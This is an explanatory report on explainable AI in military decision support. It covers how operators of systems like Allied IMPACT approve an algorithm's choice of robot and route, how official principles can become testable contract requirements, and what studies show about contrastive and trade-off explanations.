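# Explainable AI in military decision support: when to accept or reject an algorithm's choice of robot and route

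## What the operator is asked to approve

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people usable reasons for what a system does or recommends. One application is military decision support, in which software gives a person information, estimates or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Some of this software recommends which uncrewed vehicle to send on a task and by which route. The operator, who runs the mission, must then approve or refuse the recommendation.

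Officers have always approved plans that other people drew up. In *Case Study*, an ethics review for Australia's defence research agency, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) point out that an operator approving a human staff's plan can rely on a chain of people having assessed it, even without knowing the details. When software draws up the plan, there may be no such chain, and the operator may learn very little about how the software produced its recommendation.

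### Allied IMPACT and its plays

Gaetjens and her co-authors examined Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States built so that one person could control many uncrewed vehicles of different kinds. Its core is an earlier American control station called IMPACT. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that a single operator could use IMPACT to manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

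The operator calls "plays" rather than steering the vehicles. A play, a term borrowed from American football, is a preset task with a short name, such as "inspect a point" or "search an area". In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) give the example of an operator using IMPACT to have a building watched from the air. A software agent recommends a vehicle based on estimated time en route, fuel use and similar factors, and a separate algorithm plans the route, accounting for no-fly zones. Once the play is running, a monitoring component alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late. The single proposal on the screen therefore combines at least two calculations, and either can go wrong without the other, so a sensible vehicle can come with a poor route.

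Allied IMPACT combines IMPACT with seven other modules. Several affect what the operator can find out before approving a plan. COMPACT checks plans against operational policies, which in 2018 were mainly rules for keeping aircraft and routes apart. The Narrative module briefs the operator, answers questions and explains recommendations on demand. The Provenance module records how data changed and who or what changed it. Other modules are less directly related to approval. The Recommender picks out areas to watch, the Dynamic Tasking module lets the operator add or remove vehicles during a mission, and the Authority Pathway leads the operator through nine required steps before any weapon release.

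### The 2018 trial

In November 2018 the partner countries tried the system at Jervis Bay in Australia, during the Autonomous Warrior exercise. One operator managed 17 vehicles. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that only six of them were live vehicles, spread across air, sea and land. An uncrewed vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so Gaetjens and colleagues estimate that one operator could replace upwards of 68 people. That estimate is generous, because most of the vehicles in the trial were not physically there.

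In the evaluation's six live trials, an experienced operator ran the system while seven subject-matter experts watched and rated it. The scenarios covered smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. In seven simulated trials, the experts operated the system themselves and worked through 35 tasks in an hour. Missions were on average more than 92% complete. Operators responded to intruders in about 100 seconds and answered their commander's queries with over 95% accuracy, though they dropped some lower-value tasks. Six of the seven experts saw "great value" in the concept. Their trust ratings varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the immaturity of the system, the experts' understanding of it, or both.

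These results are encouraging about workload and speed, but they provide much less evidence about approval. The team's listed measures do not include how often operators rejected or accepted bad recommendations, which some laboratory experiments with vehicle operators do measure. An operator who approves everything could also achieve a high completion rate. The trial also revealed a fault that matters to anyone relying on explanations. According to Gaetjens and colleagues, the Narrative module, which describes the Authority Pathway's work, at one point described an attack on a target for which the Authority Pathway apparently showed no approval.

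The developers built Allied IMPACT to prove that the technology could work, not for deployment, and many features that a fielded system would need were rudimentary or missing. The ethics review therefore uses hypothetical scenarios to consider an imagined successor that armed forces could deploy. Related work continues. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming* reports that American and allied operators tried AI support for battle management in DASH 3, an experiment near Las Vegas.

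### What runs alone and what needs approval

Allied IMPACT does some things without consulting the operator. It monitors plans, sends unallocated vehicles on base patrol and, when necessary, carries out high-priority tasks. Command approves these functions in advance. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses the term "delegated autonomy" for a similar arrangement, in which an automatic process follows set directions and rules when it receives no other input.

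The system recommends a vehicle and a mission plan, and the operator must approve the recommendation before anything moves. This differs from actions that command authorises beforehand.

That boundary may move. Australian researchers are working on ways to gauge an operator's mental workload from voice and eye movements, so that a future system could take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. In one of the review's scenarios, such a system takes over vehicle allocation from a tired operator. It will not reassign vehicles the operator has already committed, so its choices get steadily worse as fewer vehicles remain. The screen shows a notice of each choice, but the operator is busy with something else and pays little attention, so the notices are a poor substitute for approval. Several missions fail.

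Approval also has limits. The system has a finite number of plays, and an operator who thinks of a better plan may have no quick way to enter it. Rejecting the system's plan does not by itself produce another.

### Why this choice, and how good are the numbers?

An operator looking at a recommendation needs to find out why the system chose this vehicle and route over the others, and how good the numbers behind the choice are. These questions are easy to confuse because a convincing reason tends to make the figures look reliable too. Two more of the review's scenarios show the difference.

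In one example, command wants urgent surveillance from the air, and the operator can see that the aircraft will arrive too late on the recommended route. A more direct route would briefly cross civilian airspace, and air traffic control has no objection, but COMPACT blocks it. The operator suspects that the airspace rule is the reason but cannot inspect the policy check to confirm it, so the operator approves the slow route and the aircraft arrives after the mission has ended. The operator needed to know why the direct route was blocked. Better estimates would not have helped, since the operator already knew that the aircraft would be late.

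In the other scenario, a ground robot searches a building and finds toys and children's books, so the system classifies the people inside as likely to be children. Soldiers nearby think the occupants are enemy fighters but are not certain. The system gives no confidence rating, and command treats its assessment as reliable and orders only tear gas. The occupants are fighters and inflict casualties. Even if the system had fully explained its reasons (toys, books), command would not have known how often evidence of that kind leads to the right answer.

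Allied IMPACT could help the operator with the choice but gave little help with the numbers. When it allocated a vehicle, the operator could explore why and see how the other vehicles rated. However, it could not calculate confidence in its own outputs. In at least one training scenario, the designers wrote confidence figures in beforehand and presented them as if they came from outside intelligence, which suggests that they saw a need for such figures. Under the Australian method behind the review, a system that gives advice should also give a level of confidence in it, and official principles elsewhere include similar requirements.

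### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

Writers on the subject use these words loosely, sometimes interchangeably. An explanation is information about why a system produced a recommendation or an estimate. Gaetjens and colleagues start from a proposal by the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and others that an explanation should set out the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in a form people can interpret. They add that an explanation's usefulness depends on the setting. A lawyer may want a record after the mission, while an operator needs the explanation during it.

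Transparency is broader than explainability. For an operator, it means being aware of what an autonomous system is doing, what it has decided and what it plans to do next. A map that shows a robot's position and next turn makes the robot more transparent without explaining anything. Engineers also speak of technical transparency, meaning that experts can see how the system is built, for instance by reading its source code. This is valuable to developers but unlikely to help an operator without expert knowledge much, and too much information can make the operator's performance worse.

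A model is the set of rules or calculations that turns inputs into outputs, and it is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow those steps by examining it. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha used "interpretable models" for machine-learning techniques that learn more structured or causal models, with lists of rules as an early example. They distinguished this from model induction, in which researchers experiment on an opaque model from outside and infer an approximate, explainable model of it. An explanation obtained that way describes the approximate model rather than the original.

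A single recommendation can combine an understandable rule with an opaque model. For example, anyone can follow the rule "Send the robot with the lowest average travel time," but the travel times may come from a learned model that nobody can interpret.

### DARPA and appropriate trust

Much of the vocabulary, and the aim that goes with it, comes from the Explainable AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

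David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented the plan to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which listed six questions that a user might put to an AI system. The first two, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", concern the system's choice. The next three, about when the system succeeds, when it fails and when the user can trust it, concern its reliability. The last is how to correct an error. DARPA's definition of explainable AI was similarly broad, covering a system's ability to describe its strengths and weaknesses and convey how it would behave in future, as well as to give its rationale.

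The stated goal in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. Gunning told Communications of the ACM that people need a finer model of what a system is doing so that they know when to trust it and when not to. An explanation that makes operators approve more of everything, good and bad, fails the standard of appropriate trust, even if operators like it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a project with US Air Force funding, departs from this standard by discussing what it would take for operators to "fully trust" AI systems, in the same passage that calls current explanation techniques untrustworthy.

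DARPA also insisted on testing explanations on people. Its framework covered users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task and whether their trust was appropriate. The studies eventually involved 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA presentation, Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Improving performance was harder, because the task had to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting it could get in the way.

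In DARPA's test problem for autonomous vehicles, the user received the explanation in a review after the mission and then decided which tasks to delegate in future. But the operator of a system like Allied IMPACT has to decide about the current mission before the vehicle leaves.

### A supply run

The following case is invented, but the task is realistic. *Coalition autonomous systems*, a British government account of joint trials with the United States, describes small uncrewed ground and air vehicles delivering ammunition, food and medical supplies.

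A medical post needs supplies within 40 minutes. The operator calls a delivery play, and two ground robots are available, each with its own route.

| | Robot A, valley road | Robot B, ridge track |
|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time | 32 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Standard deviation of travel time | 6 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Chance of breakdown | 2% | 6% |

The mean is the average over many runs, and the standard deviation measures how widely individual runs vary around it. Travel times follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. A robot that breaks down does not deliver. Whether it breaks down does not depend on how fast it would otherwise have travelled or on what happens to the other robot.

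The system picks the option with the shortest mean travel time, so it recommends Robot A by the valley road, which averages 32 minutes against 35 for the alternative. This calculation leaves out the 40-minute limit, the variation in travel times and the chance of breakdown, all of which matter to the medical post.

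## Writing explainability as a requirement that can be tested

If the army's contract for the delivery software required only that "the system shall be explainable", the supplier could point to the reason shown on the screen, which is that Robot A has the shortest mean travel time. That reason is true and simple, but it ignores the 40-minute limit, and the buyer would have no grounds under the contract to object. Governments' published principles for military AI are almost as vague, so a buyer who wants a useful explanation has to turn them into requirements that can be tested.

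### What the official documents ask for

In 2021 NATO's members adopted six principles for using AI in defence. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", commits them to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification and validation by the alliance or its members. The principles cover every type of AI application, including those in supply robots. But "appropriately" sets no minimum, so a supplier could argue that some software needs no explanation. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 kept all six principles and added that allied test facilities need to be able to judge whether an application complies with them. To do this, a facility would first have to decide what counts as understandable, and to whom.

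The American counterpart is the principle that AI should be "traceable", which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. These requirements concern the system in general, so an operator could complete a good training course and still not know why the software chose the valley road on a given day.

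Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), repeats that principle and adds rules for weapons. The technology in a weapon system, and the data behind it, must be open to inspection and audit and "explainable by relevant personnel". Someone on the staff must therefore be able to explain the technology, but that could be an engineer a month later, and the software need not explain anything to the operator. The interface rules come closer to what an operator needs, because they require an interface that trained operators readily understand and that gives them transparent feedback on the system's status. The directive does not cover the supply run, because it excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons.

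The Pentagon recognized that its principles were too general to test. In the directive, it told the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for putting them into practice.

In Britain, the main document is JSP 936, *Dependable AI*. Part 1 is the Ministry of Defence's policy on responsible AI, and Part 2 is a toolkit from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, for assessing ethical risk. A training case study prepared with Dstl, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, applies the toolkit to software that advises commanders. In its worst case, a commander approves a strike that the software recommended using flawed data about civilian movements. The lesson for developers is that such software should highlight uncertainties, give a clear rationale, offer alternatives and quantify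 the risks. This is more specific about what an explanation should contain than the NATO or American wording, but the case study is training material and sets no pass mark.

Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) gives project managers questions to ask on 20 topics, including explainability, along with a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. According to Gaetjens and colleagues, who were the first to apply it formally, the method came out of a single workshop and does not represent the government's views.

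### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries produced the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, which has chapters on testing, human factors and acquisition. The group offered it as "food for thought", and ministries may use it as a reference for later research, but it does not bind buyers or suppliers.

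The larger change came in the United States, where President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed January 2023 as the latest revision, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so anyone citing the 2023 wording in a contract should first check that it still applies.

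The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator with that ability could see that Robot A was running late and perhaps recall it, without learning why the software had sent it. A buyer could still argue that controllability requires explanations, since a bad plan is easiest to correct before the robot leaves.

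The update may also change which software the directive covers. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or munition that strikes. That definition would cover some systems that coordinate armed vehicles, but presumably not one that only delivers medical supplies. Just Security favours tightening the existing definitions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a new Pentagon policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order containing the policy implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A requirement written into the contract would be less exposed to such changes than one that relies on a policy document.

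### Who the explanation is for

Gaetjens and colleagues suggest first asking who needs the system to be transparent. For the supply run, there are at least four answers.

The operator has to decide immediately and needs a few relevant facts. Gaetjens and colleagues think that the operator should be able to question any decision the system makes, but that the screen need not show everything at once.

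The commander needs to know what the operator could reasonably have known. The Australian review leaves open how much an operator must have been able to know before it is fair to hold them accountable for approving a plan. It does warn that operators can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine they had little control over.

An investigator reviewing a decision afterwards needs a record of the inputs, the software version, the recommendation, what was on the screen and what the operator did. Allied IMPACT provided some of this. Its Provenance module kept the history of the data, and a separate review tool let trial staff bookmark moments, such as when an operator was struggling, and return to them later.

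Developers need technical detail that would distract an operator. Gaetjens and colleagues cite a draft scheme from a working group at ATARC, an American technology forum. The scheme rates a system from 1 to 5 on each of five factors: how explainable the algorithm is, where the training data came from, how developers selected the data, what they did about bias in it, and how they track model versions.

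One display cannot serve all these people, so a contract needs a separate requirement for each. The operator's requirement is the hardest to write because the explanation has to be usable in the time available for the decision.

### Which decisions need one

Explaining every action would overwhelm the operator. Gaetjens and colleagues take their criteria for when to explain from Doshi-Velez and her co-authors. Under these criteria, a system should explain a decision if its impact is significant, especially for people other than the decision-maker, if somebody could contest, correct or compensate for an error, or if there is reason to believe an error has occurred or will occur.

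The supply run meets the first criterion because the medical post bears the consequences, and the second because the operator can refuse the plan before the robot leaves. The third is hard to use as a trigger during a mission, because the operator often has no reason to suspect an error until they see an explanation. If the system gave explanations only when operators were already suspicious, it would give none for the mistakes that look most plausible.

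It is safer to decide in advance which types of decision need an explanation. The Australian review proposes a risk matrix for deciding which choices the software may make alone, and a buyer could use the same matrix to decide which ones it must explain. Sending an idle vehicle on base patrol needs only a log entry, while a choice of vehicle and route that awaits approval needs an explanation every time.

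A refusal by the software also needs an explanation. In the airspace scenario, where COMPACT blocked the direct route, the operator called the person who ran that module but could not reach them. On an urgent mission, an explanation is of little use if the operator has to phone someone to get it. Allied IMPACT's designers had already dealt with a similar problem elsewhere in the system by building the Authority Pathway, which shows the operator why a step towards weapon release has failed.

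In Gaetjens and colleagues' scenario of the tired operator, software makes many low-risk choices in a row, and they ask whether the risk compounds. The system could therefore be required to give a short summary after, say, every five vehicles it allocates on its own.

### What it must contain, and how fast

The list of weighted factors that Doshi-Velez and her co-authors recommend is a good start, but in the supply run it would contain only mean travel time, with all the weight. It would not alert the operator to the 40-minute limit, because it includes only the factors the software used. The content clause must separately require the explanation to state any mission limits the software ignored. It should also require the next-best option and any rule that blocked a route.

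A measure of confidence belongs there too, and the right one depends on the task. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest the probability of a correct classification for identifying a moving object as a civilian or a combatant, and the probability of success for clearing a building. For the medical post, the useful figure is the probability that the supplies arrive within 40 minutes.

Speed includes both the time the software takes to produce an explanation and the time an operator takes to use it. Engineers can time the software directly, but measuring the operator's time requires a trial with operators. Robot B averages 35 minutes against a limit of 40, so an operator who spent five minutes reading the explanation would use up the average margin.

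If the software shows less information when the operator's workload is high, the operator might concentrate better, but Gaetjens and colleagues point out that something it held back could later prove vital. The requirement should say which items the software may never hide.

### A model requirement

For the delivery software, the operator's requirement might read:

> For each vehicle and route it recommends, the system shall show the next-best option, the values it used to rank the two, the estimated chance of meeting the mission's time limit, any rule that blocked an option, and any mission limit that the ranking ignored. It shall show these items within two seconds of the recommendation, without waiting for a request, and shall not hide them when the operator is busy. Trained operators who took no part in the design shall decide within 30 seconds whether to accept each recommendation. The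 lower end of the 95% Wilson interval shall be at least 80% for both the rate at which they reject deliberately wrong recommendations and the rate at which they accept correct ones.

The numbers are illustrative. An 80% standard allows one in five wrong recommendations to get through, which might be tolerable for routine deliveries but would be far too lax for releasing a weapon.

Engineers can check the first two clauses without operators. They compare the values on the screen with those in the software's log, then change an input and see whether the recommendation and the displayed reason change together. The third clause is needed because people can still approve bad plans from a system that passes both checks.

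Test staff need to prepare the wrong recommendations carefully. They might give the route planner an old map that shows a closed bridge as open, or enter a travel time measured with an empty robot. Some explanations should look normal, as they often do when a real input is out of date. The operator must still have a fair chance of spotting the fault, perhaps from a message about the bridge, or the test will measure luck. Independent experts should agree beforehand on which recommendations are wrong. Two nearly equal routes make a poor test item, because a sensible operator could choose either.

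A test needs correct recommendations as much as wrong ones, because an operator who refused everything would reject 100% of the wrong ones. Most of the recommendations should be correct, as they would be in service, because operators who find a fault in every second plan will soon check more carefully than usual. Trials must therefore be large. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a trial needs 1,000 recommendations to include 100 wrong ones.

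A second group of operators should use the same screen without the explanation, so that the buyer can tell whether the explanation helped or the map alone would have been enough. Turek found that explanations pleased DARPA's users more readily than they improved performance, which is a good reason to make this comparison.

### How large the test must be

Suppose operators see 50 wrong recommendations and reject 45. That is 90%, well above the standard. But the buyer wants to know the rate operators would achieve over many more such recommendations, and 50 trials give only a rough estimate of it.

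The Wilson interval gives a range for that underlying rate. If n is the number of trials, p is the share that operators rejected, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 out of 50, p is 0.9 and z²/n is about 0.077. The interval is centered on 0.871 and extends 0.085 in each direction, so it runs from about 79% to 96%. Because the lower end is below 80%, the test has not shown that the standard is met.

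| Wrong recommendations rejected | 95% Wilson interval | Establishes an 80% standard? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | No |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | No |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Yes |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | Yes |

The observed rate is 90% in every row, and only the size of the test differs.

The contract should name the formula, because the choice can decide whether the system passes. A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives roughly 82% to 98% for 45 out of 50, and the system would pass. That formula is unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is close to 100%. If operators rejected all 50, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while Wilson's range would start at about 93%.

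If many teams ran such tests and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Gaetjens and colleagues describe a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true figure. This is a common shorthand, but strictly the probability applies to the method of calculating intervals, not to any single interval.

Suppliers with a good system also risk failing a small test. To establish the 80% standard, operators must reject at least 46 of 50 wrong recommendations, or 88 of 100. If their true rejection rate is 90%, they have about a 43% chance of passing the 50-trial test and about an 80% chance of passing the 100-trial test.

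### Repeated trials by one operator

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the next. A hundred decisions by one person are not independent. A careful operator will reject nearly all the wrong recommendations and a trusting one will approve many, so the trials mostly measure that person's habits. The interval would apply only to that operator's performance on this kind of task.

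Spreading the trials over ten operators, with ten wrong recommendations each, helps only partly, because one person's results tend to be alike. Statisticians estimate the lost information with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 100 trials carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. A 90% rejection rate then gives an interval of roughly 76% to 96%, so the system that passed in the table no longer passes.

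The cleanest remedy is to show each operator one wrong recommendation among many correct ones, but this would take 100 trained operators, and few armed forces could spare that many. A more practical design uses as many operators as the buyer can get, shows each only a few wrong recommendations, and accounts for differences between operators when analysing the results. The seven experts who ran Allied IMPACT in its simulated trials would be too few to represent operators in general, however many tasks each completed.

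Reusing one scenario causes the same problem. If every operator sees the same closed bridge and the clue is easy to spot, 100 rejections show only that people notice closed bridges. The faults have to vary, and operators should not discuss them between sessions.

A pass also applies only to the version the operators used in the test. Gaetjens and colleagues note that updating one module can often break its connections with the rest of a system like Allied IMPACT. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when developers change a weapon system after its initial operational tests. For an unarmed delivery robot, the buyer would have to write this requirement into the contract.

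## Explaining why the system chose this robot and this route

A contract can require the delivery software to show the values it used to rank two routes, but the operator also needs to know how the software combined them. Route planners usually reduce each option to a single number, called its cost, and recommend the option with the lowest cost. Explaining the recommendation means showing how each value contributed to that number.

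### How a planner scores an option

A planner may consider travel time, fuel use, exposure to the enemy and other criteria. If c₁(x) is the value of option x on criterion 1, c₂(x) its value on criterion 2 and so on, the usual cost function is

J(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x)

Each w is a weight, and the weights act as exchange rates. If a minute of travel has a weight of 1 and a litre of fuel has a weight of 2, the planner will add up to two minutes of travel to save a litre. The weights express somebody's priorities, so an operator can disagree with them even when every measurement is correct.

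Some conditions cannot be traded for a gain elsewhere. For example, a robot cannot drive through a wall, however much time that would save. Planners treat such conditions as hard constraints. They discard every option that breaks one, then search the rest for the option with the lowest J. That option, written x*, is the recommendation.

Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, built a planner of this kind for the US Army's robotic combat vehicles. They divided a simulated landscape into a grid of three-metre squares, 967 along each side, and gave each square a penalty. Clear squares had a penalty of 1, squares close to obstacles had a higher one, and obstacles had an infinite one, so no route could cross them. Further layers added penalties near signal jammers and possible roadside bombs. The planner summed the layers the crew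 selected and found the path with the lowest total penalty. The same vehicle could therefore take quite different routes to the same place, and a line on a map would not show which layers had produced it.

Reasonable people can weight speed and energy differently. *Traversability-Aware Cooperative Path Planning for Human-UGV Casualty Evacuation* (2026) compares ways for people and a ground robot to evacuate a casualty together. The optimized plans were on average 7.0% faster than a simpler way of using the robot, but they saved the people less energy (17.8% against 22.4%, compared with using no robot). The paper gives priority to speed because minutes can decide whether a patient lives. A commander whose exhausted soldiers have to fight again that night might prefer to save their energy. In *ARGUS*, Soares and Grilo (2025) describe a route planner for military ground robots that takes the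 mission's priorities from the commander, along with terrain data and intelligence on threats.

### Comparing the plan with an alternative

An operator who questions a plan usually has another one in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over the other, and the software can produce it by planning twice.

The operator first states the alternative as a condition, such as "use the other robot" or "stay off the valley road". The planner then searches again with that condition imposed and finds the cheapest plan that meets it, x′. This second search keeps the comparison fair, because a badly planned alternative would make almost any recommendation look good. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a tool that does this, comparing the original plan with the best alternative the planner can generate. Finally, the software reports the difference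 on each criterion:

Δᵢ = cᵢ(x′) − cᵢ(x*)

The difference in total cost is the weighted sum of these differences:

J(x′) − J(x*) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

If both searches found the true minimum, this total cannot be negative, since the planner would otherwise have chosen x′. The separate differences can be positive or negative. When lower values are better, a positive Δ counts in favour of the recommendation and a negative one counts against it.

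If a display has room for only one reason, the system has to choose which one to show. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining the choices of software that steers ships away from collisions. The method picks the criterion on which the recommended manoeuvre has the greatest cost advantage (the largest wᵢΔᵢ) and replaces the abstract cost with something a navigator understands, such as the closest distance to the other ship. The explanation is quick to read but one-sided, because it never mentions a criterion on which the alternative would be better.

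### Explaining a trade-off

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes software that explains a recommended plan by comparing it with alternatives the software finds itself. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model for planning when an action can have several possible outcomes.) For each criterion, the software sets a target somewhat better than the recommended plan's value, then looks for the best plan that meets the target, giving that criterion very little weight in the new search. If such a plan exists, a template sentence states what it would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement is not worth the loss.

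In one example, a robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the routes are otherwise the same, the planner is treating one collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of delay (5 ÷ 0.4). This gives operators a specific figure to dispute. An operator sending fragile equipment might find it far too low, while one sending blood to a dying patient might find it far too high.

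To test the explanations, Sukkerd and her co-authors recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data from 99. Each participant received three plans for a robot delivering a package inside a building, along with a price list that put a dollar value on travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each plan, they had to decide whether it was the best available at those prices. Half the plans came from a robot with different priorities. The 49 people in the control group saw the plan and its three values, while the other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with trade-off explanations.

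The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% interval 2.0 to 7.1). Under the study's statistical model, for a typical participant and question, they raised the share of correct answers from about 68% to 89% when the robot had the right priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it had the wrong ones. Despite this large improvement, about a quarter of the answers about plans with the wrong priorities were still mistaken. Participants were about as confident on those plans as on the others, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they were more likely to be mistaken.

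Some of the benefit may have come just from seeing alternatives, since the control group had to think of any better plan itself. Operators also rarely have a fixed rule for trading one goal against another. An operator who has never decided how many extra minutes to accept to avoid a collision may find the explanation clear and still not know whether to agree with it.

### When one change affects the whole team

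With several robots, giving one a different task can delay the others or change their paths. When a user asks why a certain robot is not doing a certain task, *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives that robot the task, recalculates the whole team's schedule and motion plans, and compares the result with the original. If the switch is impossible, the explanation gives the cause, such as the robot lacking equipment the task requires. Otherwise, it lists the larger changes in timing, together with the robots' abilities and speeds.

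In one example, the user moves a job from an ambulance to a dump truck, and the total time rises from about 46 minutes to 63. Another job becomes 25% quicker and a third takes 45% longer, which would be hard to work out from the assignment alone. The explanation also gives the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour), which is implausibly fast for a disaster zone. The researchers had planted this error, and the correct speed was 8 metres per second.

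In a test of the CE-MRS explanation method, 22 people each checked six plans for four rescue robots with seven tasks. Four of the plans relied on five wrong inputs each, such as a robot's carrying capacity or the equipment a task required, which participants could correct. The 11 people who used CE-MRS fixed 62.7% of the errors. The other 11, who used an earlier method that showed a table of time differences, fixed 29.5%. CE-MRS users also made fewer needless corrections, averaging 1.3 against 5.2. The earlier method was a fairly weak comparison, because it could not produce an explanation when a wrong input made the user's suggestion impossible. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much either method helped compared with having none.

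CE-MRS users were no better than the other group at recognising whether a plan was correct after they had changed it. They judged this correctly in only 18.2% of cases, against 22.7% for the other group. At least one error remained in 75% of the faulty plans they had worked on. An operator could therefore fix some mistakes, feel reassured and approve a plan that still contains others.

Sometimes the operator's information is wrong instead. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the operator's picture of the task. The software looks for a small set of corrections that makes the recommended plan optimal in the operator's picture too. If the operator thinks a bridge is open but the planner has it as closed, the explanation is "the bridge is closed". The method assumes that the planner's information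 is correct, and the CE-MRS experiment shows how risky that can be. If the explanation also gave the source and date of the bridge report, the operator could check whether the planner's information or their own was out of date.

### How many options to show

Allied IMPACT let the operator see the ratings of both the recommended vehicle and the alternatives. With these ratings, an operator can quickly spot a near tie. But each overall rating is still a weighted sum of scores on the criteria, so two vehicles rated 80 and 78 may differ on every criterion.

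Perelman and colleagues' Comparator Display splits the rating into separate criteria and plots each route's scores side by side. They tested an early version, which showed one route at a time, on ten of their laboratory's civilian staff. Participants looked at a route on a map and chose from four answers to identify which criteria the planner had used. The display brought a net improvement of 15.89%, and nine of the ten did better with it. However, everyone completed 44 trials without the display and then repeated them with it, so practice may explain part of the gain.

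Participants also found the scale confusing, so the researchers changed it. In the new version, a route with value x on some criterion gets the score

(2 − x/m) + |s|

where m is the lowest value among the routes and s is the lowest result of 2 − x/m. For the supply run, Robot A would score 1.91 on travel time and Robot B 1.81, which looks like a tie. On breakdowns they would score 2 and 0. The scale shows ratios, and 6% is three times 2%, so a difference of four percentage points would dominate the chart. The display should give the minutes and percentages as well.

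More explanation also takes more effort to read. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced ship's officers four simulated encounters and asked them to accept or decline the software's manoeuvre. All four accepted it in both encounters with only one other ship, and one officer said the planned track was clear enough without the explanation. Their ratings suggested that explanations added to the workload, although another officer thought they could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, but the results support showing one short comparison by default and letting the operator request the rest.

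In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three officers declined the planner's manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that the collision rules would not normally allow. The planner could not call another ship, so comparing its own options would not have addressed their objection.

*Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes planning for drone swarms with rules such as "if the risk is high and the task's priority is low, postpone the task". The rules that make the decision also supply the explanation. Machine learning could adjust what counts as "high" but could not rewrite the rules. This is a sensible way to keep the decision and its explanation together, but the proposal had not yet been tried on operators, and a learned meaning of "high" could drift from what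 operators understand by it. The paper's literature search found only eight publications on explainable decision-making for swarms.

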